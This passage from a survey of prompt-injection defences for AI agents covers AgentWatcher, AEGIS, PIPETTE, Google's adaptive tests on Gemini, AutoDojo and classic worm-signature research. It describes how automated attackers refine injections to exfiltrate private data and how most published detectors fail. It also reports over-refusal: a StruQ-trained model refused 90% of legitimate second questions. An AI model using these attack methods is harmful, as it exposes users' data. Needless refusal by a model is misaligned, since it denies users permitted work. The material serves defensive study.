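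For each token the agent has read, AgentWatcher calculates *a*, the average attention weight linking that token to the tokens of the proposed action. Single tokens give a noisy signal, so it averages over every run of ten:

score of the run starting at token *i* = (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *a*ᵢ₊₉) / 10.

The method keeps the highest-scoring run, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It then selects two more non-overlapping passages in the same way, which leaves about 630 tokens however much the agent has read. Some earlier methods cut the text into fixed blocks, which could split an injected instruction in two.

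A second model, the monitor, reads these passages together with the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. Ten rules written by people describe what counts as an injection, such as text that overrides the original task, requests secrets or extra work, or imitates a system message. The monitor gives a short explanation and, if it finds an injection, quotes the offending text.

For agents with tools, Wang and colleagues added rules about what does not count as an injection. One rule exempts content from a source that the user named, so that an agent can follow instructions in an email the user asked it to read. Taken literally, this rule would also exempt the hidden line in the job applicant's CV, because the recruiter told the agent to read that CV. The exemption prevents some false positives, but it also means trusting anyone who can write in the named source.

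Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Without a defence, two types of attack each succeeded 22% of the time against an agent running on GPT-4o mini. AgentWatcher reduced both rates to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks. They noted that some harmless instructions in AgentDyn were inherently hard to tell from malicious ones.

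They then tested whether a language model could write the ten rules itself. They tried three methods:

- *Direct generation.* The model wrote rules describing prompt injection without any samples.
- *Generation from data.* The model summarized 100 samples from the monitor's training data as ten rules.
- *Two-sided generation.* The model wrote five rules about what is an injection and five about what is not.

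The table compares these rules with the human-written ones. The last column shows the success rate of a simple attack hidden in long government reports that a model had to summarize.

| Rules | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | First AgentDojo attack | Second AgentDojo attack | Attack in long reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 22% | 22% | 86% |
| Human-written | 71% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
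| Direct generation | 69% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Generation from data | 65% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Two-sided generation | 71% | 1% | 0% | 4% |

All three automatic methods stopped about as many attacks as the human-written rules. The rules generated from data stopped slightly more in the long reports, but the agent completed about six fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks than it did with the human-written rules, a difference of six percentage points. The two-sided rules avoided this loss.

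Direct generation did almost as well as the other methods even though the model saw no samples. The models probably already knew enough about prompt injection, and the monitor stopped most attacks even before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it. The test therefore shows that a model can write usable rules, but it is weak evidence that learning from newly observed attacks improves those rules.

AgentWatcher is also slow, taking 8.2 seconds per check on a high-end graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues recommended using it only before risky actions. In speed, it is more like a worm system's labeller than a signature.

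### Attack and detection prompts that improve in turn

In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector that learns from machine-written attacks, as OpenAI's monitoring does, can also catch attacks written by people. Their test data were written assignments from a course at National Taiwan University, including 143 in which students hid instructions to an automated grader and 100 honest ones.

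The AEGIS detector is a prompt that describes what a language model should look for in an assignment. The attack is another prompt, designed to get a higher mark without being detected. Training improves the two in turn. First, a language model reviews the attacks that failed, writes advice on how to improve them and edits them accordingly, while the detection prompt stays fixed. Then the best attack stays fixed while the same procedure improves the detection prompt. AEGIS also stores past advice so that the model will suggest something different next time.

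An attack's score depends equally on how often it evades detection and how much it raises the mark. AEGIS measures the second part as

relative gain = (mark with attack − original mark) / (maximum mark − original mark).

Raising a mark from 8 to 9 out of 10 therefore counts as a gain of one half, and raising it from 1 to 2 counts as a gain of one ninth. A detection prompt's score is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of honest assignments it passes.

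Liu and colleagues trained the prompts for eight rounds, using 50 honest articles written by a language model. They then tested the detection prompts on the student submissions:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Honest assignments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompt | 64% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 61% | 19% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 54% | 27% |
| AEGIS before training | 8% | 1% |
| AEGIS after two rounds | 75% | 12% |
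| AEGIS after four rounds | 78% | 11% |
| AEGIS after eight rounds | 84% | 12% |

Training against machine-written attacks thus produced a detector that caught most of those written by students. This is encouraging, but the students all wanted a higher mark, whereas people who attack an agent with access to email may have many different aims. Liu and colleagues tested AEGIS only on grading.

The false positive rate would also be a serious problem in practice. If 10 of 1,000 assignments contained an attack, the final detector would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 119 honest students. One likely reason is that the average used in training weights attacks and honest work equally, as if they were equally common. One of the final prompts also told the model to report an injection whenever the author's intent was ambiguous.

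Alternating between updating the attacks and updating the detection prompt was important. When Liu and colleagues trained the prompt against a fixed set of attacks, it adapted to those and did not generalize to new ones.

The detection prompt's effectiveness also depended on the model using it. The final prompt AEGIS developed with GPT-4.1 mini caught 98% of attacks when Gemini 2.5 Flash used it, but only 39% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% with GPT-4.1 nano. Repeating the whole training process with GPT-4.1 nano brought its detection rate to 34% after four rounds, compared with 90% for GPT-5 mini. A good prompt is therefore not enough if the model that applies it has to be very cheap.

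### Number versus variety of training attacks

Developers can now generate very large numbers of attacks for training. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models because human attackers could not supply enough training examples, or varied enough ones. OpenAI said that training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 "much more robust to prompt injections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

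*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks doesn't always produce a stronger defence. It compared two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many injections and learns to write more like the ones that succeed. Each generator attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

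He and colleagues then retrained the model separately on each collection. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each. That rate was 47.5% for the model trained on 7,132 injections and 27.5% for the model trained on 4,282.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, imitation, in which the agent learns to act as it would have without the injection. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each case, with the number of training injections in brackets. The last column shows results for He and colleagues' own generator, PIPETTE-Red.

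| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

PISmith's larger collection gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but the sample is small. The largest gap, between 47.5% and 27.5%, is 19 tasks against 11. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the tasks were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The results suggest that the extra injections did not help, but they are not strong evidence of harm.

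The 40 tasks were also unusually difficult to defend, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages would probably be lower for a random selection of tasks.

#### Why more attacks might not help

He and colleagues attribute this to the generators repeating themselves. Once a generator finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such injections may learn to resist a few techniques and remain vulnerable to the rest.

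To test this explanation, He and colleagues needed a way to compare techniques separately from wording. They had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. They converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then looked for 32 basic vectors that could be combined to approximate all the others. A description *x* is then approximately

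*γ*₁*d*₁ + *γ*₂*d*₂ + … + *γ*₃₂*d*₃₂,

where the *d*s are the basic vectors and most of the weights *γ* are zero. Each basic vector represents a recurring technique, and an injection may combine several.

For a new attack, the method finds the known techniques that best match the attack's description. Another language model then scores how fully those techniques explain the attack, from 0 for an unfamiliar technique to 1 for a completely familiar one. If a generator keeps discovering useful techniques, its growing collection should explain attacks from other sources better and better.

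That did not happen with the two published generators. On a set of attacks from a different source, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or declined after early training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggested asking the same question of vendors who advertise thousands of successful test attacks, since many of those may be the same attack.

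The evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it. He and colleagues did not check the grading model against human judgments, and they acknowledged that poor coverage of techniques may not be the only cause of the difference in robustness.

#### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE-Red adds a bonus for novelty. If an injection succeeds, the generator receives

bonus = 1 − (the share of the attack that known techniques explain).

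A successful injection with a familiarity score of 0.9 receives a bonus of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 receives 0.8. A failed injection receives no bonus, so the generator isn't rewarded for strange text that doesn't work. The system updates its list of known techniques every 25 training steps, after which techniques that were recently new receive a very small bonus.

With this bonus, the familiarity score on attacks from the other source rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B. Retraining on PIPETTE-Red's injections also gave the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons. Its collections were the largest of the three, so a large number of attacks is evidently not harmful in itself. But because the collections differed in size, the experiment did not isolate the effect of variety.

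Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned guard, by contrast, improved greatly when they added more variations on the same jailbreaks. The results probably differ because the tests did. Their guard faced the same six families it had trained on, in familiar or altered form, whereas He and colleagues' agents faced attacks from other sources. More variations can help a learner recognize a known technique in new wording without preparing it for new techniques.

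#### Retraining the agent without making it timid

Retraining can also make an agent less useful. An agent that stops work whenever it sees suspicious text will resist injections but won't finish the user's task. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's injections reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. Some of the low attack success rates in the table may be partly due to agents doing less.

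He and colleagues designed a second component, PIPETTE-Blue, to avoid this. The agent learns to make two checks in its written reasoning before it acts. It first looks for instructions in the latest material it has read, then confirms that each planned action serves the user's request. It may use information from the material for the task but may not take a new goal from it.

During training, the system also gives feedback on individual tokens. It rewards tokens that the agent would be more likely to produce if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it, and penalises tokens for which the reverse is true. The system can do this because the trainers placed the injection and know where it is. Once deployed, the agent doesn't have this information and relies on what it learned.

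After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, and Llama-8B completed 41.24%, up from 40.21%. In AgentDojo, prewritten attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against either model.

#### Results against persistent attackers

He and colleagues also tested the complete system against two automated attackers that revised their injections after seeing the agent's response. Each could make about 250 attempts on each of the 40 tasks. The first percentage in each table cell is for TAP, which explores many branches of rewrites and drops the weak ones. The second is for a genetic search, which repeatedly modifies and combines earlier attempts.

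| Model | Before retraining | Earlier training-based defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 7.5% / 17.5% | 2.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% / 70% | 15% / 30% | 2.5% / 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% / 92.5% | (built into the model) | 5% / 10% |

Attacks succeeded least often against PIPETTE in every comparison. Its worst result, 10%, was four of the 40 tasks, and each task changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. On GPT-OSS-20B, successful attacks under the genetic search fell from 37 to four, a drop much too large to be due to chance.

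However, the attackers used only a small language model, with four billion parameters, to write the injections, and their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. He and colleagues expected that a larger budget might make more attacks succeed. They also ran only one cycle of attack generation and retraining, so the training attacks came from probing the original model and could not reveal new weaknesses in the retrained one.

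## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the detector

Researchers often test a prompt injection defence by running a fixed set of known attacks against it once and reporting the percentage that succeed. A detector can score well on such a test by recognizing features those attacks have in common, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. An attacker whose injection fails can write a different one, so a fixed test overstates the protection.

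### How an adaptive test works

In an adaptive test, the tester develops the attack against the defence itself, revising the injection after seeing whether each attempt worked. The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. The attacker can inspect the model's inner workings at the highest level, see the probabilities behind its answers at the middle level, and see only the answers at the lowest.

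The number of attempts and how successes are counted matter just as much. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts an attack as successful if any attempt achieves its goal, and reports success on the first attempt separately. Measuring the share of all attempts that succeed gives much lower figures. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants sent injections to a defended email assistant, only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second succeeded fully, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

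If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

At the first phase's success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, but a defence that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against most persistent attackers.

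An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defence. The participants in LLMail-Inject were trying to get past the challenge's own defences. Munirathinam ran his text patterns on 1,000 of their submissions and caught 978, but this was another fixed test because the participants had not been trying to avoid those patterns.

### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its own models. In its scenarios, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation that the attacker wrote. The conversation also contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that sends the correct detail to the attacker. The attacker knows what kind of request to expect but doesn't know the private detail.

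Three automated search programs generated injections and refined them on one set of conversations. The researchers then measured how often each program's best injection worked in other conversations, so a success rate of 70% means that one fixed text worked in 70% of them. Developing a highly successful injection against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

The researchers then tested eight defences in the calendar scenario. The fixed test used injections developed against the undefended model, while the adaptive test ran the search programs against the model with the defence in place. The table shows the success rate of the best injection from any of the three programs.

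| Defence | How it works | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Shows the model sample injections and how to treat them | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text with special tokens | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
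| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable wording | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an injection has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Asks another model to judge the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response fits the user's request, without the untrusted text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

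Adapting made the best attack stronger against six of the eight defences. Against the other two, the adapted attack did worse, probably because the defended model gave the search programs too little useful feedback. An attacker can always go back to an older injection, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate. By that measure, only the warning and the user instruction classifier remained effective.

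A user may want the agent to share private information with someone they trust, but the warning forbids this. Shi and colleagues also thought that the warning and the classifiers probably suited this simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and might do worse against more complex attacks.

False positives ruled out some defences, however well they did against attacks. In an earlier test, the retrieved data classifier flagged 31% of harmless email summaries with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Self-reflection flagged 2% with Pro and none with Flash. The harmless emails were spam. Google had trained the classifier to find content that breaks its policies, and the researchers suspected that it was reacting to the spam.

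#### What adversarial training added

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with responses that ignored them. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, so the calendar scenario tested whether the lesson carried over. The search programs then started again on the new model:

| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
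|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (one model writes, another criticizes) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, attack success rates were 47 percentage points lower against Gemini 2.5, which was trained to resist these attacks, than against Gemini 2.0. Attacks that relied on random tokens almost never worked on Gemini 2.5, but the best attack in ordinary language still worked more than half the time with email and almost always with the calendar. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

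On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. Shi and colleagues wrote that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

The training did not noticeably reduce the model's general ability, and it worked well when combined with the warning. In the calendar scenario, the best TAP injection succeeded 6.2% of the time against the combination, 94.6% against training alone, and 10.8% against the warning alone on Gemini 2.0.

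### Twelve defences against a well-resourced attacker

Shi and colleagues tested defences on one company's models. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the resources required. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they considered most likely to work. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences.

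Most of the twelve defences let through over 90% of attacks, although the majority had reported attack success rates near zero when first published. One model that its developers had trained to resist injection let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but 96% of adaptive attacks. Three of the four separate detectors (Protect AI's, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) let through more than 90%, and PIGuard let through 71%. The search program could see the detectors' confidence scores, which many real attackers could not see.

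In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, as a group, succeeded every time. Passing an automated test is therefore weak evidence that a defence would withstand skilled people. The researchers still considered detectors useful as one layer of protection, for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

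### AutoDojo's tests with a smaller budget

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who sees only whether an injection succeeded and does not know which defence is running. The paper's program generates new tests for each agent and defence it is run against, using the simulated tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

AutoDojo starts with a ranked list of existing injections. A language model reads the list, suggests why some did better than others and writes one new injection. AutoDojo places it in a document that the agent must read for several user tasks. The injection's score is the number of those tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. AutoDojo adds the injection and its score to the list, and after six rounds it reports the best injection it has written.

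Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o mini on 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attack cases. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder of the user's request | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
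| Prompt Guard (filter) | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL (limits actions) | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE (limits actions) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The filters that had done well against the fixed attack declined the most. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the new ones, and it also removed enough harmless content to make the agent fail 13 more of the 57 ordinary tasks. Results for the four defences that limit the agent's actions changed much less, and AutoDojo's success rate against them was 9% or lower on all five models. AutoDojo sometimes scored below the fixed attack, mostly against weak defences, because it is not allowed to reuse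 an existing injection.

The success rates for PIGuard, 28% here and 71% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, do not conflict, because the attackers had different budgets and information and the tests used different models. A success rate depends on the attacker the detector faced, so it means little without a description of that attacker.

Whether a filter is worthwhile also depends on the agent's model. With no defence, AutoDojo's injections worked in 8.7% of cases (34 attacks) on the newer GPT-5.4-mini. PIGuard reduced this to 5.1% (20 attacks), but the number of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 44 to 27. For a model that already resists most injections, the added protection from a filter like this may not justify the lost tasks.

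AutoDojo's success also depended heavily on the user's request. When the request named the action and all its details, AutoDojo got past PIGuard 17% of the time. When the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, AutoDojo succeeded in 13 of 24 cases, or 54%. An injection in such a document does not need to override the request, because the user has already told the agent to follow the document. The same pattern appeared in two of AgentDyn's three groups of tasks but not in the third.

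Most of AutoDojo's success against PIGuard evidently came in the first two rounds. Its success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. Ma and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a difference this small may be noise.

### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

Filters such as PIGuard are trained classifiers, while a worm-style signature is closer to a hand-written text pattern. On fixed tests, patterns usually miss more attacks than classifiers do. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) compares 75 hand-written patterns with a classifier trained on examples. Of the inputs the patterns flagged, 99.2% were attacks, but the patterns caught only 14.1% of all attacks, while the classifier caught about 96%.

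Munirathinam's patterns did better, catching 63% of his test attacks overall, so the result depends heavily on the patterns and the attacks. Patterns are precise only if ordinary documents rarely use the same phrases, and the false positive rate of these patterns also varied widely. They flagged three of 339 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks, 11% of the harmless samples from AgentDojo, and 32% of those from AgentHarm, another benchmark of agent tasks.

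He also ran a very small adaptive test on two of his other detectors. The first compares text with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he rewrote them with knowledge of its word lists. The second looks for changes in writing style, and its detection rate fell from 100% to zero. His full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks aimed at the second one, but those attacks weren't designed to evade the whole set.

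A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector, but small changes in its instructions can greatly affect how well it works. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions. The version with the 93% detection rate also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends judging detectors on their decisions to allow or block text at a low false positive rate.

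### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Missed attacks and false positives can have the same cause. If the attacks in the training data share a superficial feature, a model can learn to react to that feature. It may then miss attacks that lack it and block harmless text that has it. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless prompts to test whether such features cause false positives.

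The researchers first tested whether training against injections could teach a model to refuse whatever task comes second, since injections in training data often follow a legitimate task. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, a published method for resisting injection, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. The test was hard because many injections also look like a second task appended to a first, but users do sometimes ask for two things at once.

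In the second experiment, the researchers measured how often five detectors flagged 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and then removed those words.

| Detector | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

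The trigger words accounted for most of Prompt Guard 2's false positives and more than half of Protect AI's. They explained little of the result for FMOPS and Deepset, which also flagged about 65% of ordinary harmless prompts. Li and colleagues report that trigger words raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing two different collections of prompts. In the removal test, which changes only the words, the largest effect was 30 points.

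Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of the text may have the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) finds that classifiers that use this activity to spot harmful requests also rely mainly on typical phrasing and trigger words.

### Detectors that change between attacks

In nearly all of these tests, the defence stayed the same while the attacker kept trying. Google's search programs sent between 270 and about 175,000 queries to find their best injections against the defended models, and nobody used those queries to improve the defence. Shi and colleagues deliberately left out monitoring and limits on the number of attempts. A signature generator would use repeated failures as samples, so these tests do not measure a system that is updated after each miss.

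Ma and colleagues doubt that updating would help much. If a developer retrained a detector on AutoDojo's injections, they argue, the attacker would run AutoDojo again and find whatever the new version missed, so the attacker could always respond to the latest update. They did not test this, and their argument doesn't account for the effort each side would need. The attacker would have to find a new idea after each update that blocks a whole family of injections, but would need only a few more rounds if the update blocks a single wording. The mistake bounds for signature learning don't settle which would happen, because they assume that the correct rule stays fixed.

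Gemini's retraining is the closest these studies come to measuring an update. The retraining blocked most of the old injections, but TAP found a new one that worked in 94.6% of calendar conversations. TAP took 2,160 queries to find it, compared with 4,320 for its best injection against the previous model, so the update did not visibly lengthen the search in that scenario.

That was one update, and repeated updates might achieve more. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image-recognition models on a fixed set of attacks failed, and that the models became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training. Neither PIPETTE nor Rapid Response tested repeated updates against an attacker who adapted to each one. To measure directly whether signature generation keeps pace, researchers would have to update the detector many times, let the attacker adapt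 after each update, and record how many attempts the attacker then needs and how much harmless text the detector blocks.

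## Experiments with rules based on the weakness being exploited

Ma and colleagues' program could often get past a filter by rewording an injection, but it gained little against defences that limit what the agent can do. Worm researchers had pursued a similar idea twenty years earlier. An attacker can change most of a worm's bytes but not the software flaw it exploits, so a rule that describes the flaw should also catch altered copies. To write such a rule, a generator usually has to observe the vulnerable program running.

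### Following the attacker's data through a program

Newsome and Song's *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* presents TaintCheck, which runs a program in an emulator and examines every instruction. TaintCheck labels all data from the network as tainted. If an instruction copies tainted data or uses it in arithmetic, the result becomes tainted too. TaintCheck raises an alarm when the program is about to use tainted data for something an outsider should never control, such as the address of the next instruction.

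Newsome and Song ran 15 ordinary programs under TaintCheck with its default settings and saw no false alarms, even when they replayed 158,855 queries to a university's DNS server. TaintCheck also detected every attack they tried, including real exploits for three servers. It can miss attacks in which tainted data influences a value indirectly. If a program sets *y* to 0 when a tainted *x* is 0 and to 1 when *x* is 1, *y* ends up equal to *x*, but TaintCheck doesn't label *y* as tainted because the program never copied *x*.

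After an alarm, TaintCheck can trace the misused address back to the bytes in the request that supplied it. Three of those bytes usually have to stay the same for the attack to work, so one sample of the attack is enough to make a signature from them. For one web server exploit, the three bytes appeared in one of 59,250 ordinary connections, a false positive rate of 0.0017%. The rate depends on the traffic, as Van Gundy and colleagues found when they tested an even shorter fragment on image downloads.

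TaintCheck doesn't need a program's source code, but it has to run on the host, and it slowed programs by a factor of between 1.5 and 40. Compressing one set of files took 305 seconds instead of 8.2. Newsome and Song therefore suggested checking only some requests. If a share *d* of vulnerable servers each check a share *s* of their requests, they should detect a new worm after it has compromised about

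1 / (*d* × *s*)

servers. With both shares at 10%, that is 100 servers.

### Alerts that other machines can check

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) proposed that a few machines run slow detectors of this kind and warn all the others. Each alert contains the attack itself and marks the part that gives the attacker control, so that the machines receiving it can check that it is genuine.

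The recipient replaces that part with a reference to a harmless test function, then sends the modified attack to a copy of its own software in a virtual machine. If the test function runs, the software is vulnerable; otherwise, the recipient discards the alert. An attacker therefore cannot get a rule accepted by passing off ordinary requests as attacks, as Chung and Mok did with Autograph.

To write a filter, the recipient replays the attack and records every test that the program applies to the message before the flaw takes effect. Suppose the program adds 16 to the first byte and continues only if the result is 49. The filter then includes the condition

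first byte + 16 = 49.

The attacker is free to change anything the program doesn't test, because the filter doesn't test it either. Costa and colleagues measured how long each step took for three real worms, using one attack in each case:

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the alert | 18 ms | 206 ms | 2,667 ms |
| Verify the alert | 10 ms | 18 ms | 75 ms |
| Generate the filter | 24 ms | 273 ms | 3,402 ms |

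In simulations, an alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all the vulnerable machines. With one in 1,000 susceptible machines acting as a detector, each of the three worms infected less than 5% of the vulnerable machines.

A replay reveals only one route to the flaw, so the filter may include conditions that other attacks need not meet. The exact filter for Slammer required a longer message than the attack needed. Costa and colleagues added a broader filter that leaves out some conditions. If a message matches the broader filter but not the exact one, the machine checks it with the slow detector. For Slammer, the broader filter caught every possible variation of the attack and blocked no harmless messages. The broader filters for Blaster and Code Red could still miss attacks that moved certain content to a different position in the message.

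The filters used at most about 2% of the processor's time, but each protected machine had to keep a virtual machine running with a copy of the vulnerable software, which took 84 MB of memory.

### One rule for every attack on a flaw

In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (2006), Brumley, Newsome and colleagues defined the ideal that Vigilante's filters approximate: a signature that would match every input that exploits a flaw and no others. An attacker could not evade such a signature by changing the exploit's form. Their prototype analyzed the vulnerable program and generated a signature from a single exploit. A later version of the work, *Theory and Techniques for Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (2008), describes signatures guaranteed to produce no false positives.

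That guarantee doesn't limit missed attacks, because a rule that matched only one known exploit would also have no false positives. Caballero, Liang and colleagues wrote that the signature generators of the time still had limited coverage, and that attackers could often evade the rules with small variations. Their tool, Elcano, searched for many routes to a flaw and combined them in one compact rule. So even when a flaw has a precise condition, finding the full condition can take considerable work.

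### Length limits learned from traffic

These methods all require access to the vulnerable program. LESG, which Li, Wang and colleagues described in *Network-based and Attack-resilient Length Signature Generation for Zero-day Polymorphic Worms*, works from network traffic alone. It targets buffer overflows, in which a program copies input into a space that is too small and the excess overwrites other data. The attacker can change the content of the input, but the input must still be too long for the space to cause an overflow.

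A LESG rule specifies one field of a request and a maximum length. LESG divides the requests in the suspicious and innocuous pools into fields and compares the fields' lengths. It keeps a field as a candidate if it finds a length that the field exceeds in at most 0.1% of innocuous requests but at least 1% of suspicious ones. It then adjusts the length and discards rules that add little coverage.

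In one test, a DNS worm had to overflow a 493-byte space. LESG wasn't given this number, but it set limits between 284 and 296 bytes, which caught every copy of the worm and blocked none of 4.4 million normal connections. Across eight artificial worms based on real flaws, LESG missed at most 1% of any worm's copies and blocked at most about one harmless request in 10,000, even when noise made up to 80% of the pool.

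Li and colleagues proved a limit on LESG's errors when an attacker sends deliberate noise. If 90% of the suspicious pool were decoys, LESG would miss at most 10% of attacks and block at most 1.8% of harmless requests. The proof assumes that normal requests are clearly shorter than attacks. Blocking 1.8% of harmless requests would be too much for most networks, but Li and colleagues considered this worst case very hard for an attacker to reach.

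An attacker could also start with very long fields and shorten them whenever the rule changes, much as a worm can drop red herrings. LESG sets its limit about halfway between the shortest attack and the longest normal request below it, so each update roughly halves how much further the attacker can shorten the field. An attacker who starts with 1,024 spare bytes would use them up after about ten updates.

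LESG cannot handle every overflow flaw. Li and colleagues examined 18 and found one that no length rule could cover. The attacker nested folders until their combined path was too long, although each folder's name had a normal length. LESG also needs software that divides each protocol's messages into fields, and the team's version processed only 50 to 200 megabits per second.

### Judging what an agent is about to do

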